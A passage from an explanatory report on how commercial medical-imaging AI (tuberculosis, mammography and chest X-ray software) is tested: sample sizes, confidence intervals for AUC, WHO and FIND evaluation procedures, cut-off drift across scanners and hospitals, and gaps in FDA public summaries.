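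Difficult cases affect both software and radiologists, so comparing them on the same images can show whether a low AUC is due only to hard cases, which a fixed minimum AUC cannot do. In the table of Transpara results, the software's AUC on the Japanese cases was 0.706. Three radiologists reading the same cases together reached 0.816, so the difficulty of the cases does not fully explain the software's lower score. The researchers suggested that one reason might be that the software was trained mostly on Western women.

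Much then depends on the readers and the margin. Software can look good beside inexperienced or tired readers, and a wide margin can hide a real loss of accuracy. The mammography study mentioned earlier, on software that sets aside mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, used a margin of 5%. In one dataset, specificity rose from 88.9% to 92.4% for the average radiologist, and sensitivity stayed within the margin. If the margin means five percentage points, software in a programme that screens 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, could miss nearly 30 more cancers than the radiologists and still count as no worse.

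## How large and how independent the test must be

Software with a true AUC of 0.80 may score 0.84 on one set of X-rays and 0.76 on another, even from the same hospital, because the patients differ. If a buyer sets a minimum AUC, a weak product can therefore pass by chance, or a good one fail. Testing on more patients makes this less likely, but it doesn't help if the developer trained the software on the test images or ran several tests and published only the best.

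### How far a measured AUC can be from the true one

In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUC. This is the typical distance between the measured AUC and the true one, which an unlimited number of similar patients would give. For a measured AUC of A, from n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy scans,

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)}.

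Q₁ is the probability that two random diseased scans both score higher than one random healthy scan. Q₂ is the probability that one random diseased scan scores higher than two random healthy scans. Hanley and McNeil estimated both from the AUC, A, using Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

The formula needs these two terms because the pairs used to calculate an AUC share scans. Fifty diseased and 50 healthy scans make 2,500 pairs, but a single healthy scan with an unusually high score can put up to 50 of them in the wrong order. If all 2,500 pairs were independent, the standard error for an AUC of 0.80 would be only 0.008.

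The actual standard error is 0.0445, more than five times as large. With A = 0.80, A(1 − A) is 0.16, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. Subtracting A² (0.64) from Q₁ and Q₂ leaves 0.027 and 0.071. Multiplying each by 49 gives about 1.31 and 3.48, and adding 0.16 brings the total to 4.95. The standard error is the square root of that total divided by 2,500.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, here from 0.71 to 0.89. A test on 100 scans therefore can't distinguish a poor program from a fairly good one. The table shows the same calculation for other test sizes.

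| Diseased scans | Healthy scans | Interval around a measured AUC of 0.80 | Measured AUC needed for the whole interval to lie above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 360 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 760 | 1,500 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.82 |

A buyer who sets a floor of 0.80 has to decide whether the measured AUC or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach it. If the measured AUC is enough and the test has 50 diseased and 50 healthy scans, a program with a true AUC of 0.75 would pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true AUC of 0.85 would fail about 10% of the time. The Moscow programme applies its floor to the measured AUC on 100 examinations and lets developers try again. An unchanged program with a true AUC of 0.75 would have a 39% chance of passing at least one of three tests on fresh images.

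Requiring the lower end to reach 0.80 protects the buyer much better, but it also excludes good products when the test is small. The program with a true AUC of 0.85 would fail about seven times in ten with 100 scans, but would nearly always pass with 760 diseased and 1,500 healthy scans. A test's power is the probability that it passes a product that deserves to pass.

The total number of patients can be misleading, because most of the uncertainty often comes from the smaller group. In the table, a test with 40 diseased and 360 healthy scans is hardly more precise than one with 50 of each. Sensitivity depends on the diseased patients alone. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the analog divide*, tested Genki, a TB program from the Indian company DeepTek, on X-rays from 1,466 adults in Ho Chi Minh City, of whom 58 had TB. At the chosen cut-off, the software flagged 53 of the 58,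 a sensitivity of 91.4%, with an interval from 81.0% to 97.1%. The interval for specificity, which rests on 1,408 people without TB, ran only from 87.5% to 90.8%. So the study measured false alarms quite precisely, but its results are compatible with the software missing anywhere from about one TB patient in 30 to one in five.

A confidence interval accounts only for random error. If the researchers left out the hardest scans or used a weak reference standard, a larger test will narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

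### Five lung-nodule products on 100 X-rays

In *Independent evaluation of the accuracy of 5 artificial intelligence software*, Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues tested products from the Moscow programme on chest X-rays with and without lung nodules. Seven products could read such images, but two companies declined to have their results published. The remaining five were qXR, Celsus, Care Mentor AI, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and a Russian program for analysing digital chest images.

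The researchers started with 7.67 million pairs of X-ray and CT records. They kept patients who had a CT scan within 14 days of the X-ray, searched the reports for key words and had a radiologist review the remaining cases. This produced 50 X-rays with a nodule that the CT scan confirmed. Another 25 came from people whose X-ray and CT scan were both normal, and 25 from people whose X-ray had looked abnormal but whose CT scan showed nothing. The last group made the test harder, but the researchers excluded nodule cases with pneumonia, fluid around the lung or traces of old TB, which can confuse software in ordinary practice.

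The analysis covers 95 images because some of the programs could not process every image. The highest AUC was 0.956, with an interval from 0.918 to 0.994, which includes all the AUCs the companies had claimed (0.92 to 0.95). The best software performed well on these images, but the test was too small to show whether it was better than its maker had claimed.

Three radiologists then checked whether each program had marked the nodule in the right place and labelled it as a nodule. Without this check, a program can get credit for a correct score even if it reacted to a harmless shadow elsewhere in the lung. Under this check, the highest AUC fell to 0.812 (interval 0.744 to 0.879). None of the programs raised a false alarm at this stage, so their specificity was 100%. Since the AUC of a yes-or-no result is the average of sensitivity and specificity, the best program must have correctly marked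 and labelled about 62% of the nodules.

The drop from 0.956 to 0.812 probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The first AUC used the full range of scores, while the second used only the marks that each program made at its maker's cut-off, and a single cut-off usually gives a lower AUC than the full curve. Still, missing nearly four in ten nodules would matter to a clinic that relied on the marks. A buyer who requires an AUC of at least 0.80 would accept the best program on its measured value, but would reject it if the lower end of the confidence interval also had to reach 0.80.

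In *Empirical approach to sample size estimation for testing of AI algorithms*, Kodenko, Bobrovskaya and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the Moscow Center, used data instead of a formula to estimate how many imaging studies a test needs. They drew samples of increasing size from AI results for more than 300,000 mammograms and X-rays, and found that adding studies beyond 400 no longer changed the AUC significantly. That is four times as many studies as in the nodule test or the Center's own calibration test.

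That is a useful minimum for a stable result, but the result may still be too imprecise to compare with a given floor. Kodenko and colleagues report that their method works regardless of the share of diseased patients. But by the Hanley–McNeil formula, 400 scans give an interval of 0.76 to 0.84 if half the patients have the disease, and one about twice as wide if a tenth do. In either case, a program that scores 0.82 on 400 scans has not clearly passed a floor of 0.80.

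### WHO's sample sizes for tuberculosis software

WHO's February 2024 draft specification for prequalifying TB software gives much larger numbers. Prequalification is WHO's check of a manufacturer's full file. This eleventh revision was not final, so its requirements may change. It covers only accuracy and leaves proof of benefit to health ministries.

WHO asks for studies with a power of at least 90%. The recommended size depends on the design:

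| Study design | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Case-control: researchers select people already known to have or not have TB | 760 with TB and more than 1,500 without |
| Triage: everyone who comes to a clinic with signs of TB, assuming that 10% have it | More than 3,100 people |
| Screening: the general or at-risk population, assuming that 2% have TB | More than 15,350 people |

The test data must come from at least two WHO regions and must not overlap with the training data. At least three radiologists must read the same X-rays as the software. The radiologists and the software must not have access to each other's results or to the laboratory test results. The manufacturer must report accuracy at its recommended cut-off, disclose all relevant studies and say which it led. WHO prefers studies that enrol people as they arrive, and accepts well-designed case-control studies as a supplement.

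#### Where the numbers come from

Annex B of the draft explains the sample sizes. The software has to be non-inferior to the radiologists rather than reach a fixed score, and WHO's expert panel had suggested a margin of 10 to 20 percentage points. If radiologists detect 90% of TB patients and the margin is 10 points, the study must show that the software detects more than 80%.

The number of patients then depends on how well the manufacturer expects the software to perform. Software expected to be one point worse than the radiologists has nine points to spare before the margin. If the expected difference is five points, only five are left, and the study must measure the difference more precisely. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients is proportional to the inverse square of the points to spare, so going from nine to five should multiply it by about 3.2. WHO's calculation gives slightly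 less than three.

| Margin | Expected shortfall of the software | TB patients needed | People to screen if 2% have TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point | 257 | 15,350 |
| 10 points | 5 points | 758 | 41,900 |
| 20 points | 1 point | 90 | 6,000 |
| 20 points | 5 points | 136 | 8,300 |

All the rows assume that radiologists detect 90% of patients. If they detected only 60%, the first row would need 576 patients instead of 257, because the software and the radiologists would disagree more often.

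Because the software and radiologists read the same X-rays, only the patients on whom they disagree help show which is better. The calculation uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of patients detected only by the software with the number detected only by the radiologists. Using the same X-rays for both requires far fewer patients than giving each a separate group.

The numbers in the last column are larger than simple division gives. At a prevalence of 2%, a study should need 12,850 people to find 257 with TB. But a study that enrolled exactly that many could easily find only 240, so WHO adds a reserve. This brings the total to 15,350 people, of whom 307 would be expected to have TB.

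The draft's recommendations do not all use the same row. The 760 patients for case-control studies come from the second row, which Annex B describes as the more realistic case. The 15,350 people for screening come from the first row, which assumes that the software will be only one point worse than the radiologists. The triage figure is based on the same assumption. Under the more realistic assumption, a triage study would need 8,280 people and a screening study 41,900.

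The choice matters because the numbers in the optimistic row are based on the cut-off working as intended. In the studies behind WHO's 2021 recommendation, researchers chose each cut-off after seeing the results, so that the software detected 90% of patients. A clinic must choose its cut-off beforehand, and WHO expects sensitivity to drift downwards as a result. If a company used the smaller numbers and its software turned out five points worse than the radiologists, it would have much less than a 90% chance of passing.

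Testing subgroups raises the required sample size further. WHO wants to know how the software performs in people with HIV, people who have had TB before and several other groups, but the sample sizes in Annex B apply to a single group. If a tenth of the TB patients in a study had HIV, the study would need about ten times as many patients to give that group a full-sized sample. Few companies could afford this, which may be why WHO asks in the draft only for enough cases to calculate a confidence interval for each subgroup.

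The margin is the most debatable part. In a population of 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom have TB, radiologists with a sensitivity of 90% would miss 200 cases, and software at the edge of a ten-point margin would miss 400. A programme with no radiologists might still gain a great deal from such software, but one that already has good readers would miss more cases if it replaced them. Annex B cites the expert panel for the margin but says it found no source for what counts as an acceptable difference.

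### How six products passed in 2025

For its 2021 recommendation, WHO compared three products with human readers and hid the brand names from its expert panel. Methodological problems kept it from pooling the results across products or studies, so it gave ranges. The 2024 draft repeats them:

| Use | Human readers: sensitivity | Human readers: specificity | Software: sensitivity | Software: specificity |
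|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 82–93% | 14–63% | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Triage | 89–96% | 36–63% | 90–91% | 25–79% |

The panel concluded that the software and the readers differed little, and decided that its recommendation would also cover later products that outside testing showed to be "not inferior" to these three. That is a loose standard, because the specificity of the three in screening ranged from 23% to 66%. A new product could look much better or worse than the originals depending on which patients it was tested on, so WHO needed to test the new and original products on the same images.

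The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND) built a library of chest X-rays for independently evaluating computer-aided detection (CAD) software for tuberculosis. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2025) describes almost 20,000 X-rays from countries in five WHO regions, which FIND collected from published studies with German government funding. FIND does not share the images with developers, and it removes their access to the platform during an evaluation.

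FIND ran the tests after WHO's open call of 2024, and the advisory group discussed the results in January 2025. FIND's report, an annex to WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), gives separate results for community and health-facility screening because people who come to a clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray.

Three of the six products that WHO approved in June 2025 were from the brands it had reviewed in 2020: CAD4TB, Lunit's INSIGHT CXR and qXR. The others were Genki, VinBrain's DrAid and InferVision's InferRead DR Chest, according to Codlin and colleagues' study of Genki. WHO's announcement, as EATG reprinted it, does not include the number of products manufacturers submitted, the score they needed or the names of those that fell short.

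A buyer who reads only the announcement therefore learns that a product passed but not by how much. The number of failures matters too. If ten products were all exactly at the edge of the margin, so that none deserved to pass, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%. Luck is unlikely to explain any of the passes if six of seven products passed, but a buyer should be more careful if six of 60 did.

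#### Thailand's test of CAD4TB

Some countries run their own tests in addition to WHO's. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand tested version 7 of CAD4TB at the request of the country's TB division and reported the results in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2025). The test set contained 1,012 X-rays from five institutions. Three specially certified radiologists read each image, and their majority opinion served as the reference standard.

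The software had an AUC of 0.977. Following WHO's approach, the College compared it with the radiologists at matched settings. The radiologists had an average sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 94.1%. At the same sensitivity, the software had a specificity of 94.4%.

With 585 X-rays that the majority classified as TB, the test was large enough by most standards, but its reference standard was weak because nobody confirmed the diagnoses in a laboratory. The AUC therefore measures how well the software agrees with Thai radiologists, and the radiologists had an advantage because their own opinions helped set the reference standard. WHO's draft requires a microbiological reference standard and rejects studies that measure only agreement. The College also excluded people with HIV, whose TB is often harder to see on an X-ray.

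### WHO's target product profiles

WHO also publishes target product profiles, which are goals for companies developing new tests, not pass marks. The first, from 2014, set targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a test that decides who needs further examination. All three products in the 2021 review had a specificity below 70% in screening, but WHO recommended them because human readers did no better.

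In August 2025, two months after it approved the six products, WHO (2025) replaced the old targets with three new kinds of test, based partly on models of cost and performance. The new targets apply to any technology, including blood tests and breath tests. The Thai report lists the values:

| Type of screening test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Optimal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
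| High sensitivity and high specificity | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| High sensitivity | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
| High specificity | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

The last type suits programmes with few laboratory tests, but at the minimum level it misses up to 40% of patients.

Because the profiles contain several pairs of values, a company can usually find a cut-off that meets one of them. In the Thai test, CAD4TB met the minimum for the first type at any cut-off from 28 to 53, and for the third at any from 71 to 75. At the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60, its sensitivity was about 85%, so it met neither. The College chose the qualifying cut-offs after seeing the results and warned that clinics should not use them without local calibration.

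At a cut-off of 71, the software raised eight false alarms among 427 people without TB, a specificity of 98.1%. The interval around this figure runs from about 96% to 99%. The measured specificity meets the 98% target, but with a sample this small, the true false alarm rate could be twice as high as the target allows.

Results in the field can be lower. In Scott (2025), TB software used for community screening in South Africa did not reach the target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and it did worse in some subgroups. Using the software to choose whom to test still cut the cost per patient found and started on treatment by 20% to 53% compared with giving everyone a laboratory test, although it found fewer patients. A product that misses the target can therefore still be worth buying for a programme that can't afford to test everyone.

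### What sealed test sets prevent

FIND keeps its library closed so that it can reuse it. *Diagnostic accuracy of chest X-ray interpretation for tuberculosis* (2022), its earlier study of three products, states that FIND cannot share the data because developers might then gain access to images it needs for testing new versions. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance, also keeps a closed collection of 30,957 chest X-rays from four projects for the same purpose, and invites companies to have their products evaluated on them.

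If developers have the test images, they can train on them, and the software may then recognise those particular X-rays without getting any better at finding TB. They can also use the images to choose between versions. If a company tested ten versions of a program on the same 100 scans, each with a true AUC of 0.80 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.87 on average. Versions of one program tend to make similar mistakes, so the overestimate would be smaller in practice, but the best score would still tend to be too high.

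The Moscow nodule images are now public, so other researchers can check the labels and rerun the analysis. But a new product's high score on them is weak evidence, because its developer may have trained on them. In the Genki study, the researchers sent their X-rays to DeepTek, which ran the software and returned the scores. Nothing suggests that the company misused them, but a buyer has to trust that it didn't, and FIND's procedure doesn't require that trust.

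A sealed test can also limit selective reporting, if whoever runs it publishes every result. A company can't quietly repeat the test until it gets a good score, and it can't choose an easier set of patients. But it can still withdraw after a bad result unless the organiser makes publication a condition of entry. In Moscow, the Center ran the test, and two of seven companies still kept their results out of the paper.

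#### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders cannot inspect the images or find mistakes in the labels. The public description by Arentz and Ruhwald does not give the number of X-rays from each site, the patients' ages or the image formats, so a health ministry in West Africa can't tell how many of the patients resemble its own. FIND could publish such totals without harming the test, because they would give developers little to train on.

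The sealed library also becomes less independent with repeated use. Each time a company learns its score, it learns a little about the library, and after several rounds it may keep changes that happened to suit those images. FIND can slow this down by allowing companies only a few attempts and adding new X-rays between rounds. New X-rays cost money because they must be collected with reliable laboratory results, and at a prevalence of 2%, finding each additional TB patient means screening about 50 people.

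By the time WHO announced its approval results in June 2025, some companies may have been selling newer versions of the software they had submitted in 2024. The Lunit comparison showed that an update can keep the AUC nearly the same and still make the old cut-off unusable. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends that programmes record which version they use and test it again after a substantial update. It also notes that WHO advises a short local study before routine use, to check that the chosen cut-off reaches the intended sensitivity.

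As with FIND's study, the number of TB patients limits how precisely such a study can estimate sensitivity. If a clinic screens 2,000 people and 2% have TB, about 40 of them will have the disease. Even if the software detects 36 of the 40, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 77% to 96%. The clinic could discover that the cut-off is badly wrong, or that the laboratory can't cope with the number of false alarms, but it could not confirm a sensitivity of 90%.

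## Testing on data from several hospitals

Testing the software on thousands of patients from one hospital gives a precise estimate of its accuracy there. At another hospital, with different scanners and patients, the same version may flag twice as many scans or miss more disease. Regulators and buyers therefore often ask for data from several institutions. WHO, for example, asks for TB data from at least two of its regions. Whether this helps a buyer depends on which hospitals took part and whether the maker reports each hospital's results separately.

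### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

The software works from the brightness of each point in an image, which depends on the machine as well as the patient. Manufacturers use different detectors and process the raw signal differently, so the same breast can look sharper on one mammography machine than on another. Software trained mostly on images from one make of machine may score images from another make consistently too high or too low. A cut-off of 50 then represents different levels of suspicion at hospitals that use different makes.

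Accuracy can also vary with scan settings within one hospital. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* reports on commercial software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans ordered for other reasons. At one large hospital, its sensitivity was 71.4% on scans taken early in the arterial phase, soon after the injection of contrast dye, and 77.8% on scans taken late in that phase. Sensitivity was 56.2% on scans taken later, in the venous phase. A hospital that routinely scans in the venous phase would find fewer clots with this software than one that scans in the arterial phase.

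Patients also differ between hospitals. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) used Swedish screening data to test the effect of setting a cut-off on the wrong patients. They set the cut-offs of three AI products on women aged 40 to 49, so that each product found as many cancers as the radiologists, and then applied them to women of all ages. The false positive rates rose to between 2.3 and 3.3 times their proper level. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, in which the software detects cancer less well, so it needed a lower cut-off to match the radiologists.

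Referral patterns affect how advanced a disease is when the patient is scanned. A university hospital receives many patients whom another doctor already suspects of being ill, and a large collection of fluid around the lung is easier to detect than the small one a family clinic might see. Referral also changes how common the disease is among the patients scanned, and therefore the share of the software's flags that are correct.

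A study of chest X-ray software shows how these causes combine. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested the European-certified program hChestXR at three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian hospital, using the maker's cut-off at every site. It included only patients who had also had a CT scan. Of these, 4.7% at a hospital in Istanbul and 27.6% at one in Izmir had a visible consolidation or opacity, a patch of lung that looks abnormally white. In Istanbul, the software caught six of the 14 affected patients, with a specificity of 73%, and only 7% of its flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity but Izmir's prevalence, 38% would have been correct.

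Most of the false alarm problem in Istanbul came from the low prevalence. The sensitivity there also looks poor, at 43% compared with 77% for all four hospitals together, but fourteen patients are too few to be sure, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 67%. Some of the variation between hospitals may also come from the labels, because each hospital's own radiologists set the reference standard for its images.

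#### Shortcuts

The COVID-19 software that responded to breathing tubes had learned a shortcut, and software can also learn shortcuts from features of the hospital itself. Suppose developers collect X-rays from a specialist hospital where half the patients have pneumonia and from a clinic where few do, and the two sites mark the patient's left side with differently shaped letters. Training adjusts the software to use anything that predicts the label, including the shape of the letter, which predicts pneumonia quite well in these X-rays but not at a third hospital.

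*RoentMod*, a study of such shortcuts, lists side markers and medical devices like tubes and pacemakers among the known causes. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts, and these are harder to spot.

Testing at another hospital will not always reveal the problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcut can work in both the original and the external data. If all the hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, software that recognises portable X-rays will seem to recognise severe illness at each one.

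### The cut-off that failed in Scotland

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested Mia, a CE-marked program from the company Kheiron, on the mammograms of 55,916 women who attended routine screening at NHS Grampian, a regional health service in Scotland, between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had fixed the cut-off at 0.1117. The company had calibrated the program on several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model, but not on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions that Grampian used.

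The preset cut-off was far too low for these machines. At that cut-off, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The software still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, and would have passed almost any minimum AUC.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the examinations, which it used to calculate a new cut-off of 0.2938. They then found that the recall rate still jumped on particular dates, which differed between mammography units. The image files showed that the jumps coincided with an update to the mammography machines' software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the update and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. Nobody had changed Mia, and the accuracy of the first human reader stayed almost the same.

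Kheiron therefore set two cut-offs, 0.2712 for images from before the update and 0.4319 for images from after it. On the 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set a cut-off, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Mia would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first reader caught 261 but recalled only 5.4% of women. The hospital could not have foreseen the second problem from a list of compatible scanners, because all five units were the same make and model.

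When Grampian used a later version of Mia alongside its radiologists in 2023, it paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kheiron recommended recalibrating first, but there was no time to arrange this and get it authorised. With cut-offs from the earlier data, the software recalled 14.6% of women, which is close to the earlier rate. However, a hospital cannot avoid changing its machines for as long as it uses the software.

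### Two recent multi-site studies

#### Three kinds of machine in Switzerland

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested ProFound AI, a CE-marked iCAD product, on 22,673 mammograms from six sites of one Swiss screening programme. The sites used three models of machine. Radiologists had found cancer at screening in 115 of the 130 women who had it, and the other 15 were diagnosed within a year. The researchers first chose the best single cut-off for all the images, a score of 23 out of 100, and then the best cut-off for each machine.

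| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 74 | 35 | 21 | 130 |
| Sensitivity, shared cut-off of 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Mammograms flagged, shared cut-off | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Separate cut-off | 37 | 16 | 30 | |
| Sensitivity, separate cut-offs | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Mammograms flagged, separate cut-offs | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |

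The median Philips mammogram scored 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE, so a shared cut-off of 23 was too high for the Philips images. With separate cut-offs, the software flagged almost a third fewer mammograms and found two more cancers overall. On the Philips machine, however, it still missed eight of 35 cancers, while the radiologists had missed two.

That comparison favours the radiologists, because most of the cancers in the study are ones they had already found. Schurz and colleagues found that the Swedish radiologists had a sensitivity of 93% for cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, but 54% for those diagnosed within three years. The results with separate cut-offs also slightly overstate the software's performance, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the cut-offs on the same images. The gap between the machines at the shared cut-off is harder to dismiss,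 because the confidence intervals for Philips and Siemens do not overlap.

ProFound's licence covered all three machines. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The researchers suspect that the software was trained on too few images from Philips machines, but they could not check this because the company has not published the details.

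In the Swedish data, cut-offs that Schurz and colleagues set on GE images were too low for Philips images, and the false positive rates of the three products rose by between 63% and 442%. Philips images therefore do not always need a lower cut-off. The right adjustment seems to depend on the combination of AI product and machine, so a hospital cannot copy it from a study of a different product.

#### Google's software at English screening services

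Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software in two stages. Several of the researchers work for Google. The first stage used archived mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each service using other, earlier images. Counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, the software had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. The results held at all five services, but the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the newer of two Hologic machine models, compared with 6.3% on the older one.

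In the second stage, which began in late 2023, the software ran silently at 12 sites belonging to two of the same services in London, using cut-offs from the older data. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-offs, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The target was a rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, which the software still missed by a wide margin at the second service.

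The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both stages. The software would have met a requirement for a high AUC at several hospitals throughout both stages, including the weeks when it recalled more than twice as many women as the first readers. Each service also had its own cut-offs from the beginning, so the good results in the first stage apply to hospitals that calibrate the software in the same way. A hospital that installs it with a standard setting could do much worse.

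### What "multi-institution" can mean

A maker can truthfully call very different tests multi-institutional. Hospitals in one network often share scanner contracts, scanning protocols and staff. The six Swiss sites used three different machines but drew on one regional population and one reading programme, so they give a buyer elsewhere evidence from only one kind of patient.

Data from several countries is often a more demanding test, but the hospitals can still be similar. Basar and colleagues' four hospitals were all large academic centres, and two, in Istanbul and Sofia, carry the name of the same hospital group, Acibadem. A small rural clinic would learn little about how the software would perform on its own patients from a fifth such hospital in a third country. A small hospital and a large one in the same city might differ more than two large academic centres in different countries.

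It also matters who picked the sites. Makers tend to test at hospitals where they already have data agreements, which may be the same hospitals that supplied their training images. They can also leave out a hospital where an early trial went badly. Outside researchers have less reason to do either. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a pooled analysis of 44 studies, found a sensitivity of 77% for commercial products, all tested by independent teams on external data. Sensitivity was 88% for non-commercial programs, some of them tested by their developers on internal data. The two groups contained different programs, so the gap does not show how much independent testing lowers a score, though it is in the expected direction.

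A Canadian hospital network found a larger drop when it tested four chest X-ray programs, one of them from an outside company, on 410 local images. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) reported sensitivity 20.7 percentage points below the developer-reported figures. They had deliberately included more difficult cases than usual, and found even larger drops in those groups.

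Installation at several hospitals, which some buyers count as a qualification, is not a test at all.

### How pooling hides a poor site

Makers often add up the results from all sites and report one figure. Suppose that three hospitals test the same software:

| Hospital | Patients with the disease | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| B | 100 | 93 | 93% |
| C | 20 | 14 | 70% |
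| All three | 320 | 297 | 93% |

The pooled sensitivity of 93% has a confidence interval from 89% to 95%, so the product would meet an 85% minimum even if the buyer applied it to the lower end of the interval. The software misses three in ten cases at Hospital C, but this barely affects the pooled figure because Hospital C supplied only 20 of the 320 cases. If Hospital C had supplied 200 cases and Hospital A 20, with the same sensitivity at each hospital, the pooled sensitivity would have been 79%.

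The Swiss study contains a real case of this. Its overall sensitivity of 83.8% at the shared cut-off includes 65.7% on the Philips machines.

Pooling can also make the software look better than it is at any single site, if the sites contribute different mixtures of patients. When Schurz and colleagues combined scans of cancers from Philips machines with scans of healthy women from GE machines, the AUCs of all three products rose significantly, because the software was partly distinguishing the make of machine. A software company that collects its diseased scans from a cancer centre and its healthy ones from a general hospital creates the same problem, whether or not it intends to.

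Even a fair average is a poor guide to how software will perform at the next hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for software working alone. Its 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, is 0.73 to 0.96. If the sites really differ, this interval stays wide however many studies researchers add, whereas a confidence interval narrows. So although the average is well above a floor of 0.8, a new study could find an AUC well below it.

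### What the FDA's public files contain

A buyer can check the FDA's public summary for the number of sites where a cleared product was tested, but the summary often omits it. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the files of 691 devices that the agency had listed by July 2023, about three quarters of them for radiology. Only 127 (18.4%) gave site locations, with a median of four sites. The sample size appeared for 46.7%, with a median of 300 and a range from 5 to 374,160. Fewer than half (305) stated whether data collection was retrospective or prospective, and of these, 49 (16.1%) were purely prospective.

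The 49 prospective studies account for 7% of all 691 devices, but the true share is unknown because most files don't show whether a study was prospective. The median of four sites is also based only on files that include the number of sites, and makers with data from many hospitals have more reason to include it.

Two later surveys covered more recent devices. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed 717 radiology devices that had public documents and were authorised up to June 2024. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used the language model GPT-4.1 to extract details from 1,227 summaries published up to July 2025.

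| Survey | Devices | Several sites | Prospective testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, all specialties | 18.4% gave site locations | 16.1% of the 305 that described data collection |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717, radiology | Not counted | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227, all specialties | Rose from 20% to over 50% | About 10% throughout |

Sivakumar and colleagues also found that 29% of the radiology devices had undergone clinical testing and 8% had been tested with a human operator. These figures are low partly because the list includes many programs for processing and measuring images, which are not subject to the special controls that require better reader performance. The review does not give separate figures for software that detects or diagnoses disease, where a missing reader study would be more worrying.

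Li and colleagues found encouraging growth in multi-site testing, but they measured how often summaries mention it. Companies may have run more multi-site tests or described them more fully. Summaries average 11 pages, while full submissions often have hundreds, so a summary may leave out some tests. The language model agreed with human annotators on the exact number of sites 82% of the time, and two human experts agreed with each other on 91% of the labels they both assigned. Errors on this scale would not make a flat trend look like a rise from 20% to over 50% unless the model made very different errors on newer files.

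None of the three surveys counted how many summaries report accuracy separately for each site. A buyer who reads "four sites" in a summary knows that the maker collected images from four places, but may not be able to tell where the software was least accurate.

### What would make a multi-site requirement informative

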